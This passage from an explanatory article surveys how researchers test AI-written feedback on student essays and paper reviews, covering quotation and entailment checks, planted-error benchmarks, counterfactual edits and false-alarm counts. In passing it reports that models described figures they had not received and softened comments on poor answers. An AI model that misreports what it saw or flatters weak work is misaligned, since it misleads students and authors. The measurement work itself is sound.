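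The easiest check, which Nagl recommends, is to search the essay for the words that a comment quotes. The search should ignore differences in capital letters and spacing, and it needs a rule for quotations that leave words out. A comment that quotes "They are wrong" passes because those words are in Nadia's paragraph. If a comment quotes "A survey of 200 parents", which does not appear there, the tool can delete the comment or generate another before she sees it.

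The program also has to search only the student's work, because a model can draw on other parts of its prompt by mistake. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, found a similar mix-up in a statistics mock exam at the University of Munich. One question depended on a new table, but in 34 cases a 2023 version of GPT-4 gave feedback that used information from earlier in the exercise. A search of all the exam material could have found that information and so missed the error.

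Many comments contain no quotation at all. "You never answer the parents" is a claim about the essay that no text search can test.

### Checking claims in the comment's own words

Researchers check paraphrased claims using *entailment*. A text entails a statement if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the statement. Nadia's paragraph entails "The writer wants school to start at nine" but not "The writer has asked parents for their opinion". Existing programs estimate entailment, mostly to check summaries and answers to questions.

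Checkers do badly on reviews of research papers. *HalluPeer* (September 2026) used a language model to insert errors, such as a wrong number or a false attribution, into human reviews from machine-learning conferences, then tested whether various checkers could pick out the altered text. The table shows the correlation between each checker's answers and the truth for one conference, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

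| Checker | Whole reviews | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| True-NLI, an entailment checker | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, a consistency checker | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.2, with instructions only | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on altered reviews | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The trained model scored very well on errors produced by the same procedure as the errors it had learned from. Genuine errors are a harder test. In 1,161 real reviews from the NeurIPS 2024 conference, annotators found 20 false statements about the papers. The trained Qwen3-32B caught all 20, with a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. If that rate applies per review, the model raised about 250 false alarms. Some false alarms occurred where reviewers had quoted a paper's own exaggerated claims.

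Comments are also hard to check because people often leave the claim unstated. "Did you ask any parents?" presupposes that the essay reports no such conversation. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseCheck*, deal with this by splitting the job in two. A language model first rewrites the comment as up to six explicit statements, or premises, without seeing the paper. A cheaper model then reads the paper and estimates the probability $p_i$ that each premise is true. It judges premises about general knowledge separately, because a paper may never mention them. The comment's score is that of its weakest premise:

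$$s(c) = \min_i p_i.$$

The comment "You mention parents, but your survey of them needs a source" rests on the premises that the essay mentions parents and that it contains a survey of them. If the model gives these premises probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 (invented figures), the comment scores 0.02, and a teacher can see which premise failed.

Song and colleagues tested this on 9,267 comments, written by people or AI, that experts had already compared with the papers. The measure below is the percentage chance that the checker scores a randomly chosen false comment lower than a randomly chosen correct one, where random scoring would give 50.

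| Checker | Language technology | Machine learning | Natural sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reading paper and comment together | 63.2 | 66.9 | 67.8 |
| The cheaper model alone | 49.9 | 61.2 | 58.7 |
| Premises from GPT-5.5, checked by the cheaper model | 63.0 | 68.7 | 67.5 |

Splitting the comment into premises lets the cheaper model match GPT-5.5 (April 2026) at about half the cost, but neither model is accurate enough to delete comments unsupervised. The mistakes they have to catch were made by real reviewers, and the evidence against them may be in a single sentence of an appendix. Rewriting a comment as premises also adds errors. If "Give a reason why a later start could still work for them" became "The essay gives no reasons", the checker would reject a sound comment, because Nadia does give reasons for her own side.

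A more realistic use is to show a person the few most doubtful comments. In the language-technology reviews, 4.8% of comments contained a factual error. When the system checked all the comments on a paper together, the three it rated most suspicious included a real error in 40% of the papers that had one, compared with 29% for GPT-5.5 alone. School essays should be easier to check, since all the evidence fits on a page or two, but neither benchmark includes any.

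### Measuring how much of the work the feedback refers to

A comment can be true and still say very little about the essay. *FeedEval*, the set of trained judges that Chu and colleagues described in January 2026, includes a measure of specificity based on direct quotation. GPT-4o lists the passages of the essay that the feedback quotes. The researchers then calculate the share $R$ of feedback sentences that refer to the essay and the share $C$ of essay sentences that the feedback refers to. Specificity is the F1 score of the two, a kind of average that stays close to the lower value:

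$$F_1 = \frac{2RC}{R + C}.$$

Suppose a student receives ten sentences of feedback on a twenty-sentence essay. Six feedback sentences refer to the essay, and between them they refer to five of its sentences. Then $R = 6/10 = 0.60$, $C = 5/20 = 0.25$, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.25}{0.60 + 0.25} \approx 0.35.$$

Now someone adds a quotation to three of the four sentences that had none, each from a part of the essay that the feedback had not yet touched. "Your argument needs more depth" becomes "Your argument needs more depth, for example in 'Teenagers need more sleep than adults'". $R$ rises to 0.90, $C$ to 0.40 and the F1 score to about 0.55, although the judgement is the same and just as vague.

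Chu and colleagues call $R$ "faithfulness", but it is unrelated to faithfulness in the usual sense. It isn't quite a measure of grounding either, because a sentence can quote the essay and still misdescribe the quoted text.

The other share, $C$, called coverage, rewards length. Nadia's original comment has two sentences, one of which refers to two of her six, so it scores 0.40. Adding a remark on each of her other sentences would raise the score but make the advice she most needs harder to find. This bias toward length matters less in *FeedEval*, which only ranks different pieces of feedback on the same essay, than it would in a comparison of human and AI reviewers. In the conference reviews collected for *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026), AI reviews contained about 32 separate claims on average and human reviews about 23.

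*FeedEval* scores validity separately, but the validity judge is given only the feedback and the rubric's description of the score, not the essay. A comment on Nadia's paragraph might say, "You state an opposing view in 'Teenagers need more sleep than adults' but give no reason against it." The quoted sentence is actually her own argument, but the comment could still do well on both specificity and validity because it quotes her exactly and fits the description of level 3. In *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, which covers an Estonian university course in autumn 2025, Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026) rated 99% of the AI feedback 4 or 5 out of 5 for specificity, although in one week 19% of students' responses complained of a misreading. Comments that are specific but misread the work, like the one on Nadia's paragraph, may explain this result.

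### Swapping feedback between works

Generic feedback should fit someone else's work about as well as it fits the work it was written for. Liang, Zhang and colleagues based an experiment on this idea in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (October 2023), using GPT-4, then a leading model.

They had GPT-4 review papers that human reviewers had already assessed, and extracted the separate criticisms from each review. Let $A$ be the set of criticisms from GPT-4 and $B$ the set from one human reviewer. The overlap is the share of GPT-4's criticisms that the human also made:

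$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}.$$

Then they compared GPT-4's review of one paper with a human review of another. For journals in the *Nature* family, the other paper came from the same journal and broad subject category, such as biological sciences. For ICLR, a machine-learning conference, it came from the same year. The overlap should hardly drop if GPT-4 mostly produces generic feedback, which was the null hypothesis.

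| | GPT-4 and a human, same paper | GPT-4 and a human, different papers | Two humans, same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* journals | 30.85% | 0.43% | 28.58% |
| ICLR | 39.23% | 3.91% | 35.25% |

The drop is large enough to reject the null hypothesis, so GPT-4's criticisms clearly depended on the paper. It is harder to tell how specific they were, because this swap is a fairly easy test to pass. Two papers in the biological sciences may have almost nothing in common, so even a routine criticism may not match after the swap if it mentions the paper's topic. At ICLR, where all the papers are about machine learning, a tenth of the original overlap remained. A stricter test would swap reviews between papers that study the same question with similar methods.

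The test also can't show whether criticisms that no human reviewer made are original observations or boilerplate. They add nothing to the overlap before the swap, so they can't contribute to the drop afterwards. In the *Nature* journals, about 42% of GPT-4's criticisms matched none from the human reviewers of the same paper. GPT-4 also passed the test although it received only the first 6,500 tokens of each paper, a little over half of the average *Nature*-family paper. Some researchers who tried the system on their own work still complained that its comments were vague.

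*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, May 2026) compares reviews of the same paper and separates the *target* of a criticism, the part of the paper it concerns, from what the criticism says. Two comments on the sentence "They are wrong" share a target even if one asks for a reason and the other objects to the tone. The AI reviewers ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. A single AI reviewer picked the same target as 64.2% of a human reviewer's criticisms, but made the same criticism in only 27.1% of cases. For a second human reviewer, the figures were 43.8% and 25.8%. A swapping test that counted shared targets would therefore overstate how far AI and human reviewers agree.

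The other study, *Sem-Detect* by Duarte and colleagues, found that different AI models' reviews of the same paper resemble each other more than they resemble human reviews. This similarity may come from the models detecting the same features of the paper, or from shared habits, such as recommending more experiments whatever the paper is about. Swapping would help separate these explanations, because shared habits would keep the reviews similar even when they were about different papers.

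A teacher can test this on a small scale without software. She removes the names from the comments on ten essays for the same assignment and asks a colleague to match each comment to its essay. Random matching gets one right on average, however many essays there are. If the colleague does little better, either the comments are too generic or the essays are too similar to tell apart by their comments.

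### Faults that are not there

The most damaging failure of grounding is reporting a fault that doesn't exist, because the student may "correct" something that was right. Herklotz and colleagues read all 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4 gave 70 students in the Munich mock exam and found at least one error in 167 of them, or 7%, even though the model had been given the correct solutions. The error rate was about 11% for feedback on incorrect answers and under 3% for feedback on correct ones.

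In ten cases, a student had correctly written that people spend 0.3021 euros more on holidays for each extra euro of income. The feedback marked this wrong and gave the right answer as 30 cents, the figure in the model solution. A few errors were inventions, such as birds and fishes in feedback on a table about dogs and cats. A text search would catch the birds and fishes but not the 30 cents, because that figure is in the model solution. Catching that error requires knowing that 0.3021 euros is 30 cents to the nearest cent.

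The 7% is a broad count because it includes explanations that were merely misleading for beginners. But one person did the first reading and a colleague checked only the flagged cases, so some errors may have been missed. The model was also more than two years old by the time the paper appeared. Herklotz and colleagues cite 2023 work by Hellas and colleagues on programming exercises, in which models reported problems that the students' code did not have.

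Invented faults in reviews of research papers are often false claims that something is missing. One reviewer complained that a method had been tested only on Gopher, a language model that outsiders could not use, but an appendix reported results with a publicly available model. Song and colleagues call this error "neglect". Neglect and misunderstandings of the paper account for almost all the factual errors in the language-technology reviews they studied.

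A claim that a paper omits something takes a lot of work to check, because someone has to search the whole paper, including the appendices. Many such claims are correct, so treating them all as suspect would not work. A comment on a figure that the model never received is easier to catch, provided that someone kept a record of what went into the prompt.

A comment may also recommend a publication that doesn't exist. Comparing the comment with the student's work won't reveal this, so the tool has to look up the title in a library catalogue or database. Even if it finds the publication, someone has to read it to see whether it supports the comment.

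### The right sentence, misjudged

A comment can pass all these checks and still be wrong about the work. The best evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who recruited 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature*-family journals. The scientists judged whether the main point of each criticism was correct and clearly stated. The AI reviewers could read each paper's text, supplementary files and code, and had to support every criticism with quotations.

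| Reviewer | Criticisms judged correct |
|---|---|
| Top-rated human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% |
| Lowest-rated human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% |

Between 14% and 18% of the AI criticisms failed, even though they included quotations. The exact figures are uncertain because two scientists rating the same criticism agreed 85.8% of the time, which is only modestly better than chance when most criticisms are correct.

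Few of these failures seem to be grounding errors. Song and colleagues reused the ratings and had GPT-5.5 sort the criticisms that the scientists had rejected with a written explanation. It classed many as errors of judgement, such as treating a trivial concern as important. Only 2.5% of the natural-science comments in the collection, which came from both human and AI reviewers, misstated the paper. Even a perfect grounding check would therefore have missed many of the rejected criticisms.

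The scientists' remarks support the same conclusion. Kim and colleagues trace most of the incorrect AI criticisms to three weaknesses: losing track of material across a long paper and its supplements, a limited grasp of how a particular subfield works, and a tendency to inflate minor issues. A grounding check could in principle catch the first, but a reader has to know the field's standards to notice the other two.

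The same can happen with a fourteen-year-old's paragraph. A comment could accurately quote "They are wrong", correctly describe it as the shortest sentence in the essay, and advise Nadia to make it longer. But a longer sentence without a reason would still be at level 3.

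## Does the feedback change when the quality of the work changes?

Suppose Nadia adds a good reason why the parents could cope with a later start and resubmits her paragraph. She gets the same 3 and the same comment, "You mention parents who drive to work at eight. Try to develop this point." The comment is true of both versions, so it would pass a grounding check each time. But the feedback lacks sensitivity because it stayed the same when her paragraph improved, so it gives her no sign that the second version is better.

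To test whether feedback depends on quality, researchers usually edit a single piece of work and compare the feedback on the two versions. Comparing the feedback on separate strong and weak essays is a poor test because strong essays also tend to be longer and contain fewer spelling mistakes, and the feedback might depend on those features instead.

### Changing one thing at a time

A counterfactual test has five steps:

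1. Choose one quality of the work, such as whether the essay answers an objection.
2. Edit the work so that this quality changes and as little else as possible does.
3. Generate feedback on both versions with the same program, prompt and settings.
4. Compare the two pieces of feedback by score, by number of criticisms or by content.
5. Repeat the comparison with harmless edits, and check that the edits to quality make a bigger difference.

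The harmless edits are a control. Comments on two nearly identical essays will differ a little anyway, because programs usually pick tokens partly at random and one changed word can affect everything the model generates afterward.

For Nadia's paragraph, the test might look like this:

| Edit | Effect on quality | What sensitive feedback would do |
|---|---|---|
| Add "because the school could open its library at eight" after "They are wrong" | Better | Raise the score to 4 and stop asking for a reason |
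| Delete the two sentences about the parents | Worse | Lower the score to 1 and ask for an opposing view |
| Change "maths" to "math" | None | Keep the score and the advice |

The clause about the library also makes the paragraph longer, so a program that rewards length would give the paragraph a 4 as well. A careful tester would add another control of about the same length that gives no reason, such as "They are wrong, and I will go on saying so."

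### Better words and shuffled sentences

Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, ran an early test of this kind on essays by school pupils learning English. They edited the essays in eight ways. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, then scored and wrote feedback on each original and its edited copy. Three linguistics students read 200 pairs of feedback, 25 for each kind of edit, without seeing the essays. For each pair they answered one question, such as which feedback pointed out spelling errors more clearly or more often. They could also answer that the two were similar or that they were unsure, and the majority answer counted.

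| Edit to the essay | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and sentence structure upgraded | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Words swapped within sentences | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Language errors corrected | 72% | 4% | 24% |
| Spelling errors added | 68% | 0% | 32% |
| Subject-verb agreement errors added | 48% | 0% | 52% |
| Sentences shuffled within paragraphs | 40% | 4% | 56% |
| Vocabulary and sentence structure simplified | 32% | 0% | 68% |
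| Sentences shuffled across the whole essay | 20% | 8% | 72% |

The feedback reflected changes to the wording far better than changes to the order of ideas. Wang and colleagues suggest this is partly because the original essays already had simple vocabulary, agreement errors and weak organisation, so the feedback mentioned these problems both before and after the changes. One published example, an essay about parks, fits this explanation. After the researchers added spelling errors, the list of misspellings in the feedback grew from two to almost thirty, while the criticism of abrupt transitions appeared in both versions.

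If that explanation is right, the feedback mainly failed to show how serious a problem was. "The ideas do not flow logically" applies both to a loosely organised essay and to the same essay in random order, but a student would want to know how badly organised her essay is.

The perfect result for upgraded wording is weaker evidence than it seems, because that edit also corrected the language errors and rewrote nearly every sentence. There were no harmless edits for comparison, and each row has only 25 pairs, so a single pair changes the result by four percentage points.

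The scores had a similar weakness. On a separate set of essays from the TOEFL English test, upgrading the wording raised GPT-4 Turbo's average score by 0.66 on a five-point scale, while shuffling the whole text lowered it by only 0.29. The same shuffle lowered the scores from older scoring models, which the researchers had trained on marked essays, by 0.06 or less. Yet these models' agreement with human markers was about 0.74, against 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo, where 1 is perfect agreement. A program can evidently match human grades fairly closely while barely responding to sentence order.

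### Breaking the logic of research papers

A more demanding test is whether the feedback changes when a paper's reasoning is faulty. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) describes a sound paper as a chain in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions together support a finding. Dycke and Gurevych had GPT-4o-mini break one link at a time in 133 accepted papers from AI and language-technology conferences, which gave 391 faulty versions.

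Some edits inflated a finding, for example by changing a claim that a system outperformed certain earlier systems into a claim that it outperformed "all existing models". Others added an unsupported claim, such as a further 7% improvement that nobody had measured. The rest changed a result so that it no longer supported the conclusion. A reviewer can detect most of these faults by comparing parts of the paper with each other, without knowing the wider literature.

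The researchers also made 540 harmless versions, which switched sentences between active and passive, changed American spelling to British, added minor language mistakes or rearranged the layout. The harmless edits altered slightly more text on average than the harmful ones, so the amount of editing alone could not explain a bigger reaction to broken logic.

They compared the reviews of the original and edited papers on three measures: the number of comments about the soundness of the research, the share of positive statements, and the overall score. Let $r_i$ be the review of an original paper, $r'_i$ the review of an edited version, and $m$ one of the measures. The *average treatment effect*, a term from the study of causes, is the average change over all $N$ edited versions:

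$$\text{ATE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(m(r'_i) - m(r_i)\bigr).$$

A good reviewer would make more comments about soundness and fewer positive statements on the faulty versions, and would give them lower scores. On the harmless versions, the average change in each of these three measures should stay near zero.

The team tested twelve reviewing set-ups. Most were ordinary prompts to models such as GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the others included models trained on real reviews. No set-up showed a significant difference between the effects of broken logic and harmless edits on any measure.

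To rank the systems, Dycke and Gurevych divided the gap between the two effects by the spread (standard deviation) of the changes after harmless edits:

$$z = \frac{|\text{ATE}_{\text{critical}} - \text{ATE}_{\text{neutral}}|}{\sigma_{\text{neutral}}}.$$

Suppose that harmless edits lower a reviewer's score by 0.1 points on average, with a spread of 0.8, and that broken logic lowers it by 0.2 (invented figures). Then

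$$z = \frac{|-0.2 - (-0.1)|}{0.8} = 0.125.$$

In the best real system, broken logic shifted the score by about an eighth of its normal variation ($z$ = 0.126, averaged over the three measures), which nobody reading a single review would notice.

A test that finds no change might be too weak to detect one, so the researchers built an artificial reviewer, the oracle, that always reacts to the planted fault. It paraphrased an existing review of the original paper and, for each faulty version, added a comment on the fault and lowered the score. The oracle reached 1.702 and differed significantly on every measure. With the spread in the example above, the faulty versions would have to score about a point and a half lower to match that.

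The oracle result shows that the test can recognise a reviewer that reports every fault, but it is weaker evidence that the test can recognise one that reports only some. If a reviewer noticed the fault in one paper in four and lowered the score by half a point each time, the faults would lower its average score by only 0.125. Its $z$ would be about 0.16, barely above that of the best system tested. The oracle's $z$ probably also had a smaller denominator, because paraphrases of one review should vary less than reviews written afresh.

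Fresh reviews varied a great deal. On a sample of 48 papers, the researchers compared reviews of the original and harmlessly edited versions, dividing the number of shared statements by the number of distinct statements across both reviews. The result ranged from 0.27 for one of the trained reviewers to 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini, or about four and seven shared statements if each review has ten. The automatic matching of statements was right only 78% of the time, so the true overlap may be somewhat different. Still, with this much variation, an author who fixes a fault and sees a milder review can't conclude that the fix was the reason.

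Not every edit introduced a clear fault. Human checkers judged that about 90% of a sample damaged the paper's soundness, but they often disagreed, for instance about whether adding the word "significant" was a fault. The experiment tested only automatic reviewers, so it is unclear how many human reviewers would have objected to the same edits.

### Looking for one known mistake

A simpler test is whether the feedback mentions a planted error. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) ran this test in *ProReviewer* on 115 of the faulty papers from the previous experiment. Their system, also called ProReviewer, reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims to check and questions to resolve. It runs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and mentioned the planted error among the paper's weaknesses in 27% of cases. The best competing system, which used a model about fifty times larger, did so in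 21% of cases, and two systems trained on reviews did so in 2% and 5%.

So some reviewers react to broken logic, but too rarely for an average to show it clearly. Some faults appeared in ProReviewer's log but not in its final review. A reviewer with limited space has to leave things out, but the author reads only the review and won't see the faults it omits.

Other researchers have planted different mistakes, with results from 12% to over 70%.

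Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, put 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference. Each error contradicted something left unchanged elsewhere in the paper or its figures. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the altered papers and 165 unaltered ones. Alharbi varied whether the models received the figures and which institution, if any, the authors appeared to come from. Neither affected error detection. For the faulty papers, the models received either an ordinary prompt or one with an added instruction to check numbers, figures and references against each other. Three runs per condition produced 9,900 reviews.

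In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran eleven systems on the papers in March and June 2026. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) used papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics, to compare a single prompt with OpenAIReview, a University of Chicago lab's program that checks a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) inserted 1,164 contradictions into versions of 257 AI papers and sorted the contradictions by how close they were to the paper's main claims.

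| Study | Reviewer | Planted errors reported |
|---|---|---|
| Alharbi | Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, ordinary prompt | 12.1% |
| Alharbi | The same models, told to cross-check | 22.2% |
| Fang and colleagues | ProReviewer on Qwen3-8B | 27% |
| Litvak | Reviewer3, a commercial tool (lowest result) | 30% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5.5, single prompt | 59.8% |
| Teo and colleagues | Their own system on Claude Sonnet 4, main claims only | Over 70% |
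| Litvak | GPT-5.5 with high reasoning (highest result) | 71% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview | 71.6% |

### Why the results differ so much

Much of the variation in results comes from the model. With the same papers and the same single prompt, Nguyen and colleagues got 14.7% from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 31.0% from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 54.3% from Claude Opus 4.7 and 59.8% from GPT-5.5. The most negative results, including Dycke and Gurevych's, came from models older or smaller than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Teo and colleagues separated the effect of the model from that of the system around it by putting Claude Sonnet 4 into an older reviewing system that had used a GPT model. Detection rose considerably, and their own system design then produced another large gain.

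Detection also depends on the kind of error. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 reported 85.2% of flaws in experimental design but only 47.3% of small changes to formulas, such as a flipped sign. Pixtral-Large caught about two thirds of invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" improvement with a p-value of 0.08. Neither of Alharbi's models caught any reversed trends, such as accuracy described as falling when the tables show it rising. In Teo and colleagues' experiment, detection was generally lower for contradictions farther from the main claims.

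Errors also differ in what a model needs to know to find them. Dycke and Gurevych point out that earlier work had reported GPT-4o-mini finding around 40% of errors, many of which a model could spot by remembering the correct version. A model could catch a mistake in a standard formula this way, but to catch an exaggerated conclusion it has to compare the conclusion with the paper's own results.

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch. Litvak pooled the output of all the systems and found that together they caught 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers reported all their measures and exclusions, and also whether they had registered their plan in advance. No system flagged either omission. This matters for students because the fault in Nadia's paragraph is also an omission, although her rubric lists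 a reason as something to look for, and a psychology paper comes with no such list.

Adding a one-sentence request to check the work nearly doubled error detection in Alharbi's experiment, though 78% of the errors still went unreported. Reviewing the paper passage by passage raised GPT-5.5's score from 59.8% to 71.6%, and weaker models gained more.

Giving the models more material didn't always improve their reviews. The models Alharbi tested reported fewer errors and gave higher scores when they also received the figures. When they didn't receive the figures, half of their reviews described figures anyway, although the instructions were to write "not assessable".

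Finally, the studies count success differently. Teo and colleagues generated four reviews of each paper and counted an error as found if any of the four reported it, so an author who gets a single review should expect a lower rate. Nguyen and colleagues required a comment to quote the altered passage, at least roughly, and to explain the right error. In most of these studies, a language model decided whether a comment matched.

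### Finding a fault and recognising it

A model that misses an error may have paid little attention to the passage, or it may have considered the passage and seen nothing wrong. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) almost entirely removed the need to search for the error. It gave models two short descriptions of the same experiment, one faithful to a published paper and one with a flaw inserted, and asked which was sounder. The median edit changed 2% of the text. Models saw each pair twice, with the order of the descriptions swapped, and got credit only if they chose correctly both times, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

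This October 2026 study includes the newest models in any of these experiments. Claude Opus 5 was right on 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs and was right on 79.6% of the rest. The older Claude Opus 4.6 was right on about 43%. These figures probably understate what the models can do, because the researchers had removed pairs that were easy for several models, and they estimate that 14% of the remaining pairs are invalid.

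Models sometimes preferred the flawed design because it was more specific, more open about its procedure or closer to common practice. One model praised a design for disclosing that information had leaked into the experiment, even though the leak was the flaw. A model judging Nadia's work could make the same mistake and give her a 5 for the empty sentence "Studies show that parents adapt".

Choosing between two versions is easier than writing feedback because comparing them reveals the passage that matters. A student submits only one version, so the program has to find the weak sentence without a comparison. The planted-error studies of written reviews used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and the gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 suggests that newer models would do better in those studies too.

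### Did anyone count the false alarms?

A program that objected to every sentence would report every planted error, so the percentages above mean little unless we also know how many of the other objections were wrong. These studies mostly did not measure that.

Litvak acknowledges this. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 errors. Without reasoning, it made 704 comments and caught 66. Some of the remaining comments must concern real faults in the original papers, but nobody checked how many. The systems that caught more errors tended to make more comments, which may explain part of their advantage. Pooling several systems raised the number of errors caught to 93, but it would also pool their false alarms. Even if all 512 comments were correct, an author would have about fifty to read per paper.

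Nguyen and colleagues did not measure false alarms in their benchmark either, but they have some evidence from users. A public version of OpenAIReview, running on Claude Opus 4.6, produced 27,587 comments. Users liked 407 of them and disliked 283. A language model classified 109 of the disliked comments as raising a problem that did not exist. The votes show that false alarms annoy people, but they cover only 2.5% of the comments, so they don't show how common false alarms are.

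Two people checked 120 of ProReviewer's criticisms against the log and the paper. The cited log entries supported 98.3% of the criticisms, and 87.2% of the entries matched the paper. The second figure measures grounding, although Fang and colleagues call it "faithfulness". Neither figure measures whether the criticisms were fair.

Teo and colleagues also ran their automatic scorer on reviews of unaltered papers, which didn't contain the planted contradictions. It correctly recorded no detection 99.9% of the time, so lucky matches are unlikely to explain the high detection rate. A teacher could make the same comparison with essays by planting an error in ten of them and counting how often the program also reports that error in the originals.

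### Real errors and real differences in quality

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Readers who checked 50 of the contradictions planted by Teo and colleagues judged that 34% did not fit well with the surrounding sentences. The researchers also tested their system on papers whose authors had withdrawn them because of an error. It raised a concern similar to the stated error in 26% of cases and the exact error in 16%. These papers came mostly from theoretical mathematics and physics, for which the system was not designed, and some withdrawal notices were vague. Even so, the drop from over 70% is a reason not to treat the planted-error rates as rates for ordinary work.

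Papers also differ in overall quality, and results conflict on whether the feedback reflects this. On Alharbi's unaltered papers, human reviewers gave average scores of 3.4 to clear rejections, 5.4 to borderline papers and 6.8 to clear acceptances. Working from the text alone, both models gave all three groups averages between 7.0 and 7.2, so an author couldn't tell from the score which group their paper was in.

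Nguyen and colleagues counted comments, assuming that weaker papers should get more of them. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made an average of about 22 comments on weaker papers and 16 on stronger ones. In 83% of pairs of a weaker and a stronger paper, it made more comments on the weaker one. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the averages were 14 and 13, and the weaker paper got more comments in 61% of pairs.

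Stronger models may well be more sensitive to quality, but the evidence is inconclusive because the models may have learned during training which papers became famous. The papers dated from 2021 and 2022, and the researchers defined quality by citations, awards and reviewers' scores. Alharbi chose papers from a later conference to avoid this problem.

### Drafts, strong students and weak students

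Teachers change what they comment on as a student's work develops. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* compares six language models, including Gemini 2 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, with one instructor of a university composition course. The instructor's comments about the assignment's requirements fell from 29% on first drafts to 7% on final drafts, while praise rose from 27% to 85%. The models wrote almost no praise at any stage, but several changed how often they pointed out mistakes or asked for more detail. The prompt specified which draft they were reading, though, so they could have changed their comments without detecting any improvement in the writing.

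The instructor also gave strong and weak students different feedback. Praise made up 42% of the comments to students with higher grades and 27% of the comments to the others, whose feedback focused more on the assignment's requirements. Feedback from four of the models differed between the two groups in one type of comment, and feedback from the other two didn't differ in any. These models are old as of December 2026, and another instructor might not have adapted in the same way.

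A comment's type matters less than whether it identifies what a weak student has misunderstood. "Add a reason" points out what is missing from Nadia's paragraph, but it won't help her if she thinks "They are wrong" is already a reason.

Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, looked for this difference in feedback on 3,041 answers to computer science questions at a Spanish university. They compared teachers' feedback with feedback from DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite. In the table, "weakest answers" are those that teachers scored 0 to 2 out of 10.

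| Share of comments that contain | Teachers | The three models |
|---|---|---|
| Missing content, all answers | 77.7% | 60.3–88.5% |
| A misunderstanding, all answers | 15.0% | 4.8–7.4% |
| A misunderstanding, weakest answers | 31.5% | 5–7% |
| Praise, weakest answers | 22.6% | 47–57% |
| A suggestion, weakest answers | 3.3% | 60–77% |

The models identified missing content about as often as the teachers, but they rarely identified a misunderstanding, even in the answers where teachers found the most. This may be partly because the prompt contained an ideal answer, which led the models to check for what was missing. The models' comments were also less than half as long as the teachers'. The models did better on suggestions, since the teachers seldom told the weakest students how to improve.

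Zhao and colleagues classified the comments by searching for words such as "incorrect" and forms of "confuse". A tactful correction like "remember that a unit test covers one component" contains no such word, so the search could miss it. If the models phrase their corrections more gently than the teachers do, the real difference is smaller than the measured one.

The models' comments on the weakest answers were gentler than the teachers', and their tone changed little as the grades rose. On a scale from −1 for negative wording to +1 for positive, the teachers' comments averaged −0.07 on the weakest answers and +0.45 on the best, while the models' comments averaged between +0.17 and +0.26 on the weakest. The models' scores followed the teachers' grades fairly closely, with correlations of about 0.8. A very poor answer would therefore usually get a low score from a model, along with a comment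 almost as positive as the one on a good answer.

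## Does the feedback stay the same when only irrelevant things change?

To test feedback for invariance, researchers leave the work unchanged and vary the author given in the prompt, what the user says about the work, or how the user words the request.

The test also needs a control in which the model judges exactly the same input more than once. Suppose the paragraph gets a 3 under Nadia's name and a 4 under the name Oliver. That difference is little evidence that the name affected the score if the paragraph also gets a 3 and then a 4 on two tries under Nadia's name.

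### The same work, run again

Scores can be very stable when a model regrades the same work. *Explain Your Code* (2026) had a language model grade transcripts of oral programming exams, then regrade 50 of them five times each. The repeated scores correlated at 0.978, and for 44 of the 50 transcripts, all five scores were within 5 points of one another.

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found much less stability in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The model rated 11,513 research papers three times from their abstracts, and the rankings from different runs had an average correlation of only 0.363. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the exam sample was chosen to range from weak students to strong ones, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, and because an abstract gives a model little information.

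Human reviewers vary too. In a 2021 conference experiment, two committees made different accept-or-reject decisions on 23% of the papers they both assessed. *APRES* (2026) reports that language models were more consistent than that.

Comments change more than scores do. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) varied one condition at a time, such as the version of GPT-4o or a part of the prompt. The scores hardly changed, but the comments were only "decently similar".

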